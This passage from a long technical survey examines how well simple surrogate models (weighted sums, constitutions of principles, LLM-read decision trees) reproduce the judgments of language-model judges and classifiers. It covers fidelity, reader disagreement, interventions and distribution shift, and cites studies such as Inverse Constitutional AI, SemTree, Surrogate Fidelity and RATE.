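A surrogate could agree closely with Haiku overall and still get the effect of "you" wrong. Yue and Vance prove that labels with a kappa of 0.9 against the human labels could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, and their argument applies to any two sets of labels. To detect such an error, a researcher would have to check the surrogate's agreement with Haiku separately for comments with and without "you".

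### Cues that a model does not use

A text's words may indicate the correct answer without influencing the model's answer. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers based on words and short word sequences separated the two groups well, but the language models did not, and they often treated AI texts as more human than the human ones.

A word-based classifier trained to predict the true authors would therefore be accurate but a bad surrogate for the judge. In lens model terms, the cues were valid, but the judge did not use them or used them in the wrong direction.

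A surrogate that reproduces a model's final labels might still reveal little about its judgments. In a pilot test with short chat messages, four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each identified at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. A rule that always answers "human" would therefore match at least 84% of each model's answers on those messages without using the text. The models' confidence ratings contained more information. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings distinguished AI from human messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a surrogate of its confidence could capture information that a surrogate of its labels would miss.

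The same lens-model approach gave less conclusive results on whether hotel reviews were genuine. For authorship, however, Laubrock changed how a model used the cues by adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to its training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages, so a surrogate with one fixed set of word weights could not have described the retrained model on all three kinds of text.

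## Surrogates whose inputs are read by a language model

Any program can search a post for a banned word, but applying the rule "remove the post if it is demeaning" requires someone to judge whether the post is demeaning. In many recent surrogates, a language model makes judgments like this, as it did for the 87 attributes in JudgeProfile. A surrogate's weights may therefore fit on one page even when the model that supplies its inputs has billions of parameters.

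Building a surrogate involves proposing the features, reading their values off each input, and combining the values into a decision. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) assigns these three jobs to a "discoverer", an "annotator" and an "executor". For the 16-word filters in the previous section, a statistical procedure picked the words, a text search checked each input for them, and a weighted sum combined the results. A language model can do any of these jobs. In LAMP, the target model does the first two by naming the factors behind its own answer and rating their importance.

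### Preferences compressed into principles

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They started from a set of recorded choices between two answers and looked for the short constitution that best reproduces them. Formally, the task is to find the constitution c that maximizes

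agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p₀ stands for the recorded choices, p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes with constitution c in its prompt, and n for the maximum number of principles allowed. Because the formula includes M, a constitution's score depends on the model used.

A language model first receives one pair of answers with the recorded choice and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A clustering program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant". The method discards principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

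Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human choices from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o agreed with most of these choices without a constitution, and adding one did not improve agreement. They therefore also flipped every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as correct. GPT-4o matched 27% of the flipped labels without a constitution and 66% with one derived from 65 other flipped pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance.

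All these figures measure accuracy on human preference labels. If an LLM judge had supplied the labels, the same procedure would have produced a surrogate for that judge, and the agreement would have measured the surrogate's fidelity. The result on the original labels would still warn against crediting the principles for high agreement, because a model that already shares the judge's preferences can reproduce them without a constitution.

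Findeis and colleagues point out that the Rashomon effect applies to constitutions too. Clifford and colleagues later gave an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. A constitution proposed and applied by DeepSeek v3.1 matched 65.7% of the choices, and one from GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%. The first favored answers that discuss personal relationships or stay in character, while the second favored answers that invite the user to say more or give advice on managing cash flow.

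### The same principles, combined in different ways

In the original method, the language model receives the whole constitution, then reads the principles and combines them in one step to pick an answer. The constitution does not specify what to do when one principle favors the more detailed answer and another favors the shorter one. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this omission matters by separating the reading from the combining.

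They used three preference datasets and six language models, giving 18 combinations. For each combination they selected 30 principles, and the model voted on every principle for every pair. They then compared five ways to reach a decision. In the first, the language model read the constitution and chose for itself. A majority vote counted the votes, and a priority vote followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate on the training data. The last two methods were a decision tree and an ensemble of trees, both fitted to the votes.

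The table gives averages on test pairs, first for principles from the original method and then for refined ones. Random guessing would score about 50% in every column.

| Combining method | Match with the language model: original | Match with the language model: refined | Accuracy on preference labels: original | Accuracy on preference labels: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | – | – | 64.5% | 65.5% |
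| Majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 71.0% | 75.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 67.3% | 74.8% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Ensemble of trees | 72.8% | 76.5% | 61.3% | 64.6% |

The two "match" columns measure fidelity to the language model with the constitution in its prompt. But Clifford and colleagues chose the principles and fitted the trees to predict the preference labels, not the language model's decisions. A rule fitted to those decisions, as JudgeProfile's weights were, would probably match more than 73.4% of them.

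The match is low partly because many of the original principles were very narrow. For example, one favored answers with more specific hashtags, and another favored answers without unnecessary spacing. On average, a principle applied to about 17% of test pairs, so the 30 principles produced only about five votes per pair. When the votes are tied, the majority rule defaults to the first answer, but the language model can still use criteria that are not in the constitution. Some of its 64.5% accuracy therefore comes from those criteria.

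Overfitting also made the majority vote less accurate. Clifford and colleagues had selected the 30 principles to make this vote as accurate as possible on the training pairs, where it reached 69.5%. Its accuracy fell by almost nine points on new pairs, while the language model's fell by about two.

To refine the principles, they tested each candidate on up to 100 pairs and dropped those that rarely applied or were often wrong. When a candidate was moderately accurate, they showed a language model pairs it had judged correctly and incorrectly, and asked for a better version. The refined principles each applied to about half of the test pairs, so each pair received about fifteen votes. The majority vote then came within a point of the language model's accuracy, and its agreement with the model's decisions rose by five points.

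However, refinement also moves some of the work of combining principles to the language model that reads the inputs. One refined principle favors concrete details except when the prompt asks for brevity. Among the original principles, detail and brevity could be separate items that the combining step had to balance. Now the language model balances them before it votes. The majority vote may match the model better partly because each vote contains more of the decision.

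### A short vote and an enormous tree

Clifford and colleagues prove that if d is odd and each of d principles votes for A or B, a decision tree that always gives the majority verdict needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, or leaves. This makes it harder to judge whether a tree with a few dozen leaves is simpler than a sum over 31 features.

To see why, take any leaf at which the tree decides for A. The path to that leaf must include at least (d+1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise all the unchecked votes could be for B and change the result. At most (d−1)/2 votes remain unchecked, so the leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns of votes. A wins in half of all 2^d patterns, or 2^(d−1). Covering them takes at least

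2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

leaves. For 31 votes this is 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The true number is far higher, since a tree that checks one vote at a time and stops once either side has 16 has about 601 million leaves. A priority vote over 31 principles needs only 2 × 31 + 1, or 63. Each principle leads to A, to B or, if it does not apply, to the next principle.

One sentence can describe a majority vote, even though a tree needs many leaves to represent it. The number of leaves measures how simple a rule is as a tree, and the same rule can be very short in another form. A weighted vote can reproduce a priority vote exactly if each principle has twice the weight of the next. But with 31 principles, the first then needs about a billion times the weight of the last, and few people would find those weights easier to read than an ordered list.

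When a language model reads a surrogate's inputs, the number of readings per decision may matter more than the number of leaves. A majority vote uses every principle each time, while a priority vote can stop at the first one that applies. Fewer readings leave less for a person checking the decision to verify.

The lemma covers only trees that match the majority vote on every possible pattern. Most patterns never occur in practice, so a small tree can still agree with the vote on most real pairs. Clifford and colleagues fitted trees that matched the vote on 74.7% of test pairs with the original principles and 83.7% with the refined ones, and the ensemble reached 89.9%. They suggest that the lemma may explain why single trees predicted the preference labels less accurately than the majority vote. Another possible reason is that they had selected the principles to suit the majority vote.

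### Readers that disagree about the same feature

Language models don't always apply a plain-English principle in the same way. Clifford and colleagues gave all six models the same 60 original principles. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair 82.8% of the time. When both thought it did, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, and a similar test with refined principles gave 73.0%. When one model applied the original principles twice, its votes agreed 80.5% of the time, even at temperature zero.

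Clifford and colleagues conclude that models interpret principles differently, but noise accounts for much of the disagreement. Different models disagreed on 27.8% of votes, and a model disagreed with itself on 19.5% when asked again, so repetition alone would produce about 70% of the disagreement. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered average agreement. Without it, agreement between models on the original principles was about 75%.

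Other measurements show that the choice of reader matters. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and check whether answers to questions were accurate. Differences between models were the largest source of variation in both tasks, and switching models changed leniency in the accuracy check by up to 56.1 percentage points. Models also don't necessarily agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each attribute, two judges' readings matched 76.5% of the time, about as often as their overall verdicts (76.7%).

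If readers differ, a rule fitted to one reader's answers may fail with another's. Gao, Ding and Sun (2026), in *SemTree*, provide a striking example with decision trees whose nodes are questions for a language model. *ACT* (2025) had already built trees of this general kind. In SemTree, the reader answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the fitting procedure picks the question with the largest information gain at each node:

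IG(q; S) = H(Y_S) − Σₐ (|Sₐ| / |S|) · H(Y_Sₐ)

S is the set of cases that reach the node, Sₐ is the subset for which the reader gives answer a to question q, and H is the entropy of the correct decisions Y. Entropy is zero when all cases in a set have the same correct decision, and rises as the decisions become more mixed. A question is therefore useful if the reader's answers separate cases that need different decisions, even if those answers are wrong.

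Gao, Ding and Sun tested the trees on ShARC, a dataset in which a user asks whether a written rule, such as one about tax credits, applies to their situation. The correct decision is yes, no, irrelevant or "more information needed". In every row of the table, the reader was JEV, a commercial model that picks from listed options instead of writing text.

| Method | Accuracy on 8,276 test cases |
|---|---|
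| Tree built on another reader's answers | 47.87% |
| Tree built on JEV's answers to 12 questions | 64.39% |
| Tree built on JEV's answers after a round of new questions | 67.70% |
| JEV decides directly | 68.23% |

The two readers differed widely on one question, which asked whether the user's situation confirms a condition that the rule requires. On the same 5,243 cases, the first reader answered "yes" 199 times, "no" 5,044 times and never "unknown". JEV answered "yes" 2,156 times, "no" 1,843 times and "unknown" 1,244 times. These totals mean that the two readers disagreed on at least 61% of the cases. The drop to 47.87% could also be due to the choice of questions, because the first tree drew on a different pool of 20 questions.

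JudgeProfile's surrogates also lost fidelity when they received another judge's readings but kept their old weights. A surrogate's weights or tree describe a rule only together with the language model that read the inputs, so anyone who publishes such a surrogate has to name that model too.

The ShARC figures measure accuracy, and the trees are not strictly surrogates, because Gao, Ding and Sun fitted them to the correct decisions. The near tie between 67.70% and 68.23% does not mean that the last tree copies JEV's direct decisions, because two methods with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 36% to 99% of cases, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

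### Checking one reading at a time

The main argument for these surrogates is that a person can check each reading separately. Gao, Ding and Sun give an example from Chinese e-commerce, where a policy bans claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns the development of minors. When they gave JEV the whole clause as one question, it flagged 42 of 65 listings, 24 of them wrongly. When they split the clause into one question about the claim and another about minors, false alarms fell to 5, but missed violations rose from zero to three.

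JEV missed one violation because it judged, with a probability of 0.51, that a claim in a listing for a seaweed calcium product concerned minors. The listing called the product a "height-growth artifact" and didn't mention children. A reviewer who sees JEV's two answers can correct the second and rerun the rule. If JEV had returned only "no violation", the reviewer would not have known whether it had overlooked the claim or misapplied the exception.

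Readable steps also let a person find flaws in the rule itself. The ShARC tree contained two questions that could be deleted without changing any final decision, although JEV had to answer one of them in 1,786 test cases.

In another test, Gao, Ding and Sun sorted customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. Of the first tree's 553 wrong decisions, 542 involved at least one wrong answer on the path through the tree. After adjusting the threshold for a "yes", they reworded 14 questions and retrained the reader on 83 corrected answers, which raised accuracy from 84.83% to 86.16%. This task suits the method well because each question asks whether a message belongs to a certain group of categories, so the correct category determines the right answer to every question. Questions about whether an answer is "clear" or a post is "demeaning" can't be checked this way.

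Correcting a surrogate's readings can make it worse at predicting the language model it is meant to copy. Suppose a moderation model mistakes a quoted insult for an attack and removes the post. If a reviewer corrects the reading of "demeaning" from yes to no, the surrogate will wrongly predict that the model keeps the post, whereas the original reading led to the right prediction. Comparing the two predictions still shows that the model may have misread the post rather than followed a bad rule.

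### How much of the verdict is already in the reading

A constitution could consist of the single principle "select the better answer". If the target model applied it, the resulting decisions would match the target's usual ones about as often as the target agrees with itself when asked again. No constitution could be much shorter, but this one would explain nothing, because the target would still make the whole judgment itself when applying the principle.

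Actual principles fall between this extreme and features that a short program could detect. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "provides a numbered list format" matched people's choices in 73.4% of the AlpacaEval pairs to which it applied, though it applied to only 12.2% of pairs. A program could check for numbered lists without a language model. But one of the refined principles from Clifford and colleagues favors accurate and complete answers that are neither too wordy nor too thin, which is close to asking which answer is better.

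Scores for separate features can also reflect the overall verdict through the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences scores for particular qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in essay scoring as the correlation that remained between trait scores after adjusting for other influences. The correlation averaged 0.264 across the language models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters can show the effect too. The correlation was about 0.26 in one group, although another group showed almost none (0.00 to 0.07).

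One precaution is to ask about each feature in a separate call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main runs. Cao and colleagues also used a separate call for each attribute. Clifford and colleagues instead listed several principles in one prompt and told the model, when uncertain, to choose the answer that "fits better overall". This instruction may have let the model's general preference influence its votes, which would make the majority vote agree more often with the model's own decisions.

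A similar problem occurs in concept-based models, which are neural networks that predict named features and then base their decision on them. Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe "leakage", in which the model uses information in the predicted features that their names do not cover. For example, a predicted probability of 0.6 for "demeaning" might also indicate that the post contains a threat. Yes-or-no readings leave less room for extra information, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that they leak too. In J-Miner, Gao and colleagues found that also training the text reader on the verdict raised fidelity but made the readings less accurate.

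The ShARC tree uses one answer in a way that its question does not suggest. The tree's first question is whether the user's situation confirms a required condition. JEV answered "unknown" in all 502 test cases for which the correct decision was "irrelevant", and the tree checks for relevance only after that answer. The "unknown" thus serves as a first sign that the rule has nothing to do with the user's question. Anyone who reads the tree can see this, but it could easily go unnoticed in a large set of fitted weights.

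Defenders can reply that every rule in words depends on a capable reader. A human moderator also needs a complex brain to recognize a demeaning post, but we still call a one-line policy against such posts simple. This reply works if independent readers largely agree, because the reading then does not depend on the hidden standards of the model under study. JudgeProfile offers some support for the reply, since its surrogates did as well on average with the judges' majority readings as with each judge's own. A judge's private preferences could hardly have entered through readings that came mostly from other judges, though preferences the judges share could have.

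## Whether the match survives when the inputs are changed

Suppose an LLM judge always picks the more detailed of two answers. In 950 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, the more detailed answer is also longer, so the rule "pick the longer answer" matches the judge 95% of the time. A researcher then pads the less detailed answer in every pair with empty sentences until it is longer. The judge still picks the more detailed answer, so the length rule now matches 0% of its choices.

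The judge works the same way in both tests. The length rule's match rate is the share of pairs in which the longer answer is also the more detailed one, and that share depends on where the pairs come from. If a tenth of next month's pairs resembled the padded ones, the match would fall to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. Real datasets also differ in this way. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the preferred answers tended to be the more verbose ones in one dataset and the less verbose ones in another.

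The judge chooses by detail and ignores length, but a fitting procedure can still pick the length rule because detail is harder to measure. On the ordinary pairs, the length rule matches 950 of the judge's 1,000 choices, failing only on the 50 exceptions. A rule based on detail would match all 1,000 if detail were measured perfectly. But if the language model that reads the answers misjudges which one is more detailed 10% of the time, the detail rule matches only 90% of the choices, and a procedure that has to choose between the two rules will pick length.

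Researchers can test a surrogate on changed inputs by collecting new data, such as posts from another forum, and measuring fidelity again. They can also intervene by changing one part of an input x to get x′, then comparing the surrogate's predicted effect, g(x′) − g(x), with the actual effect on the language model's output, f(x′) − f(x). Researchers learn more about what the model's judgments depend on from an intervention because they know what changed.

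### Removing one sentence at a time

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examined when researchers can study an open language model to learn about a closed one. Its surrogates were therefore language models themselves, and none had been fitted to the targets. The study compared agreement on answers with agreement on interventions for eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It did not include Claude or GPT-5 models because they do not give users the necessary probabilities.

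The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question x, the researchers recorded ℓ(x), a model's log-odds for "true" over "false". They then removed one sentence at a time from the passage, the question or the instructions, and recorded how much each removal changed the log-odds:

Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the sentence)

Across the 55 pairs of models, the median squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds was 0.718. This measure ignores differences in scale, so it is 1 even if one model's log-odds are always twice the other's. For the effects of the 27,516 removals, the median r² was 0.451, and all 55 pairs had a lower r² than for the log-odds. Even for the most similar pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, r² fell from 0.956 to 0.826.

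Random variation explains almost none of this drop. After running every model five more times, Chlenski and colleagues estimated that noise alone would leave r² at 0.913 or higher for every pair. To estimate how much two models would agree without responding to what a sentence says, they shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position, in questions with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. This left a median r² of 0.175, mainly because removing the question moves any model away from its answer. The observed 0.451 is about a third of the way from this baseline to the limit set by noise. For passage sentences alone, the median was 0.404 and the baseline 0.017, so agreement there depends almost entirely on content.

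Smaller changes produced less agreement. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, median agreement fell to 0.168. The drop was about as large among the open models, whose outputs do not vary between runs.

Replacing the general instructions given to the models before each question raised the average r² for the answers from 0.385 to 0.480 on 400 items about whether one statement follows from another. Yet the r² for how far the new instructions shifted each answer averaged only 0.092. A researcher who checked only whether the models still agreed under the new instructions would have missed this weak match in the shifts.

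### The part played by the correct answer

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 makes the models' disagreement about reasons look larger than it is. Accuracy alone makes models that are usually right agree with one another. Suppose two models both have average log-odds of +5 when the correct answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 3. If both answers are equally common, the correlation is 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74, and r² is 0.54. Among questions with the same correct answer, however, r² is zero. Accuracy doesn't raise the correlation between removal effects in this way, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels any constant difference between "true" and "false" questions.

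Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for each correct answer:

| Questions | Median r², answers | Median r², removals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly closes once the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses when both models are right. The reversal calls for some caution because keeping only questions that both models answered correctly cuts off part of the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. *Surrogate Fidelity* presents these figures as a diagnostic alongside the main result. An earlier version of its abstract stated, without this qualification, that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behavior.

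Agreement on answers is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, those that agreed more on the answers also tended to agree more on the removals (rank correlation 0.94). This supports the view that a surrogate's predictions are informative about reasons, at least among surrogates of the same type.

### Whether this carries over to simple surrogates

The study does not show how a short formula would do in the same test, though the test would work for any surrogate that predicts log-odds. A language model can read the altered text in full, whereas a weighted sum of words responds only to the words on its list. If a deleted sentence contains none of those words, the sum predicts no effect, and if it contains two of them, the sum predicts the same effect whatever the rest of the text says. This suggests that simple surrogates would do worse, but they have the advantage of being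 fitted to the target's decisions, which the language models in this study were not.

Chlenski and colleagues included one simple rule, which picks the passage sentence that shares the most content words with the question. They compared how often this rule and Qwen 2.5-14B found the sentence whose removal had the largest effect on GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most on a single sentence, Qwen found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time and the word rule found it 63% of the time. A random choice would have found it 29% of the time. On the other questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

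Qwen was also a poor guide to other models' mistakes. When one of six closed or remotely hosted models answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the same sentence had the most influence on both answers only 40% to 49% of the time, even on the third of questions that suited Qwen best. When Qwen made the same mistake, the figure was 66% to 80%. An auditor who wants to explain a model's errors therefore needs a surrogate that makes the same errors.

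Interventions on simple surrogates have mostly tested whether the feature with the largest contribution matters, as in the removal tests in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. A harder test is to predict the size of each effect. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) included a simple surrogate in such a test. The researchers paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed, such as by turning praise for the food into a complaint, which gave 15,089 texts in all. The surrogate was a logistic regression that predicted a classifier's output from four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), each positive, negative or not mentioned. To predict the effect of an edit, the researchers switched the value of one aspect and recalculated the surrogate's output.

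They compared this surrogate with several other explanation methods, some of which used the classifier's internals. Most methods did no better than a baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and runs the classifier on that review. The classifiers were older and smaller than current language models, but the test shows that a method can identify meaningful concepts and still predict their effects poorly.

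### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

In an earlier experiment, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when the inputs become unfamiliar (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on strings of nested brackets such as ([]){}. The task has an exact rule that each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep.

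A transformer finds the relevant earlier bracket through attention, which compares lists of numbers representing different positions in the string. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to as few as four numbers and left the rest of the network unchanged. The compressed network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the compressed network often gave different answers. Compression also made the network worse at nesting deeper than 10 levels, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

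Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the position with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so someone relying on it would have expected the original to handle deep nesting better than it did.

The results were less uniform on computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs, then simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but just as often on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the program. When one component was simplified, the match on these names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which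 a network can often predict from nearby characters.

One likely cause is that the researchers chose the compression using 1,000 training strings. It kept the strongest patterns in those strings, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for deeper nesting. Including unfamiliar strings might help, but compression could still lose a feature that is important for new inputs if that feature accounts for little of the variation in a network's internal states.

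These simplified networks kept most of the original's parts, so a short formula fitted only to outputs could easily do worse. But bracket matching depends on one exact rule, while moderation decisions often draw on many partly redundant cues, so moderation may be more like the parts of the code task where the gaps were small.

Later tests have found similar failures in other simple models. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network trained to predict house prices using data from districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity fell to 0.289 in the lowest tenth of incomes, where the network's behavior was strongly nonlinear, but stayed stable in the highest tenth. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a tool for reading a small network's internal states. The tool became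 steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from those used to fit it, while a version that adapted to the new inputs stayed close to the network.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a related failure in language models, where probes built on sparse autoencoders worked on familiar data but not on shifted data. According to the paper, the probes failed because the original data did not determine which features should carry over. The length example has the same problem. If length and detail had agreed in all 1,000 pairs, fitting could not have shown which one the judge used.

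None of these later experiments fitted a short, readable surrogate to a current language model's decisions and then measured its fidelity on a new kind of text. The size of the drop for such surrogates is therefore unknown.

### Cues that predict the answer without being used

A simple feature that predicts the correct answers can also predict the decisions of a model that is usually right. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such features in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

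Logistic regressions trained to predict the correct answers used only surface features of the questions, such as single words, pairs of adjacent words and readability scores. On 9 of the 19 benchmarks, their predictions agreed with the correct answers at a kappa above 0.2. On two of those, about corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning, kappa was above 0.6. A program that uses only surface features could therefore do well on tests meant to measure reasoning.

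These regressions could match a language model's answers well even though they are not surrogates. Suppose a word rule is right on 80% of two-choice questions, a language model is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the time. That would be the word rule's fidelity even if the language model used none of the rule's cues.

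Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs that models use the cues by comparing their accuracy on questions the word rule had answered correctly with their accuracy on the rest. A model that relies on the cues should do better on the first group. They tested 44 language models from 11 developers and found moderate evidence of this difference for the models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons.

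Pacchiardi and colleagues call this evidence "not conclusive" because questions with telltale words may also be easier in other ways, in which case a model that reasons properly would show the same difference. To settle the matter, researchers would have to alter the questions so that the telltale words no longer point to the correct answer. The paper cites a 2019 study by Niven and Kao that did this for older models, including BERT. Accuracy was poor on the altered questions, which showed that the models had been using words such as "not" to choose between arguments.

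### Fitting surrogates to altered inputs

If ordinary inputs cannot separate two features, researchers can create inputs that do. In the length example, adding 56 padded pairs to the 1,000 ordinary ones would be enough to make the fitting procedure pick the detail rule. The length rule would still match 950 choices, but now out of 1,056, or just under 90%. The detail rule would match 90% despite its measurement errors.

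Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, built this idea into the fitting procedure. Their surrogates minimize a sum of two errors:

L = a · D(f(x), g(x)) + b · D(f(x′), g(x, c))

Here f is the target, g is the surrogate, x is an original restaurant review and x′ is an edited version. The code c names the edit, such as "food: negative". D measures how far two outputs differ, and a and b are weights. The first term rewards the surrogate for matching the target on original reviews. The second rewards it for predicting the target's output on the edited review from only the original review and the code.

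The researchers tried 19,684 pairs with human edits, and 74,574 pairs in which another real review with the desired aspects took the place of the edited one. Both approaches predicted the effects of edits in the CEBaB data better than earlier methods. But these surrogates are neural networks about as hard to interpret as their targets. A researcher could fit a weighted sum with the same two-part error, though the sum might be unable to make both parts small.

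The altered inputs used for scoring should also include kinds of change absent from the surrogate's training data. A surrogate fitted to padded answers might learn to discount padding but still fail when someone turns an answer into a bulleted list.

### When the altered inputs are unnatural

Altered inputs can be so strange that the target's response to them is little evidence of its normal behavior. Deleting a sentence may leave a passage that nobody would write, and Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that their removals may therefore have had unintended side effects.

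Burger measured how often adding random noise, a common way of altering inputs, produces impossible ones. He used census records with five features, including age, working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the altered records were impossible, mostly because a gain or loss had become negative. Most people have neither gains nor losses, so noise makes each value negative half the time and at least one of them negative 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Drawing from similar real records instead produced no impossible records.

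The choice of altered inputs can also change a surrogate's explanation without changing its fidelity. In another experiment, Burger fitted local surrogates to samples of similar real records, then shuffled some or all of the features within each sample and fitted the surrogates again. Their average squared error on real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases. Drawing a second sample without shuffling changed it in 8%. With LIME's sampling method, the error rose to 0.017 and the most important feature changed in 90% of cases. That method differs from the others in several ways, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. These experiments used tables of data, and the percentages may differ for text.

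For text, a language model can write more natural alterations, but it often changes more than the researcher asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score answers and help developers train language models. When they used GPT-4o to change one property of a text, such as its length, it also corrected typing errors. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then also measure the effect of those corrections.

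Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o shortens a long answer and then lengthens it again. The researchers compare the scores of the two rewrites and leave out the original. Both rewrites have had their typing errors corrected, so the corrections cancel out. This works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the property being tested.

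To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, and the double rewrite correctly gave an effect near zero. Comparing the reviews without rewriting them wrongly suggested that beginning with a vowel lowered the score, as did using a single rewrite.

They then applied the method to several leading reward models. Length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested, and they conclude that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how researchers measured it. One model had been designed to correct another's length bias, and its improvement was also smaller than it had seemed. The result concerns reward models, not LLM judges, but shows that the problem in the length example occurs in practice.

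*A Judge Should Know What Changed* fixed its list of edits before running any judge. Some edits change what a claim says, for example by replacing "some" with "all" or removing a hedge. A control edit adds a clause that only restates something already in the sentence. If a control edit affects a judge's output as much as an edit that changes the claim, the judge may be responding to the extra words.

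Even a natural, carefully controlled change to the input can measure a different effect from the one a researcher has in mind. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write job applications, interviews with nurses and posts about medical symptoms from explicit causal rules. In the job applications, an applicant's gender influenced education and work experience, which in turn influenced the applicant's rating. When the researchers changed the gender, they let education and work experience change too, and had GPT-4o write the application again. A person editing an existing application would probably change only the words that indicate gender.

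The difference affected which explanation methods seemed to work. Toker and colleagues measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two changes would have the larger effect on a model's output, where guessing would be right about half the time. The best method, matching, finds a similar existing text that has the desired feature, and it was right 74% of the time. Asking a language model to edit the text was right only 49% of the time, although it had done better than matching on the CEBaB reviews. The researchers suggest this was because people had written the edited reviews in CEBaB, and language models are good at imitating human edits. A surrogate that correctly predicts the effect of editing one word in an application may therefore be wrong about how the model would judge the applicant if their whole history had been different.

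## How a faithful surrogate can mislead

People usually read a surrogate to decide something about the model it copies, such as whether to let that model advise judges. They can make the wrong choice even when the surrogate matches almost all of the model's decisions on ordinary inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani worked out when this can happen and tested it on law students.

### When a surrogate counts as misleading

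Their definition compares two judgments. Let O(E) be 1 if a person who has seen only the surrogate E would trust the target B, and 0 otherwise. Let O*(B) be 1 if B deserves trust, and 0 otherwise. The surrogate is misleading if

O(E) ≠ O*(B)

A surrogate can mislead people into distrusting a sound model as well as into trusting a bad one. Nobody can directly observe whether a model deserves trust, so Lakkaraju and Bastani showed the model itself to some participants and used their verdict as the standard.

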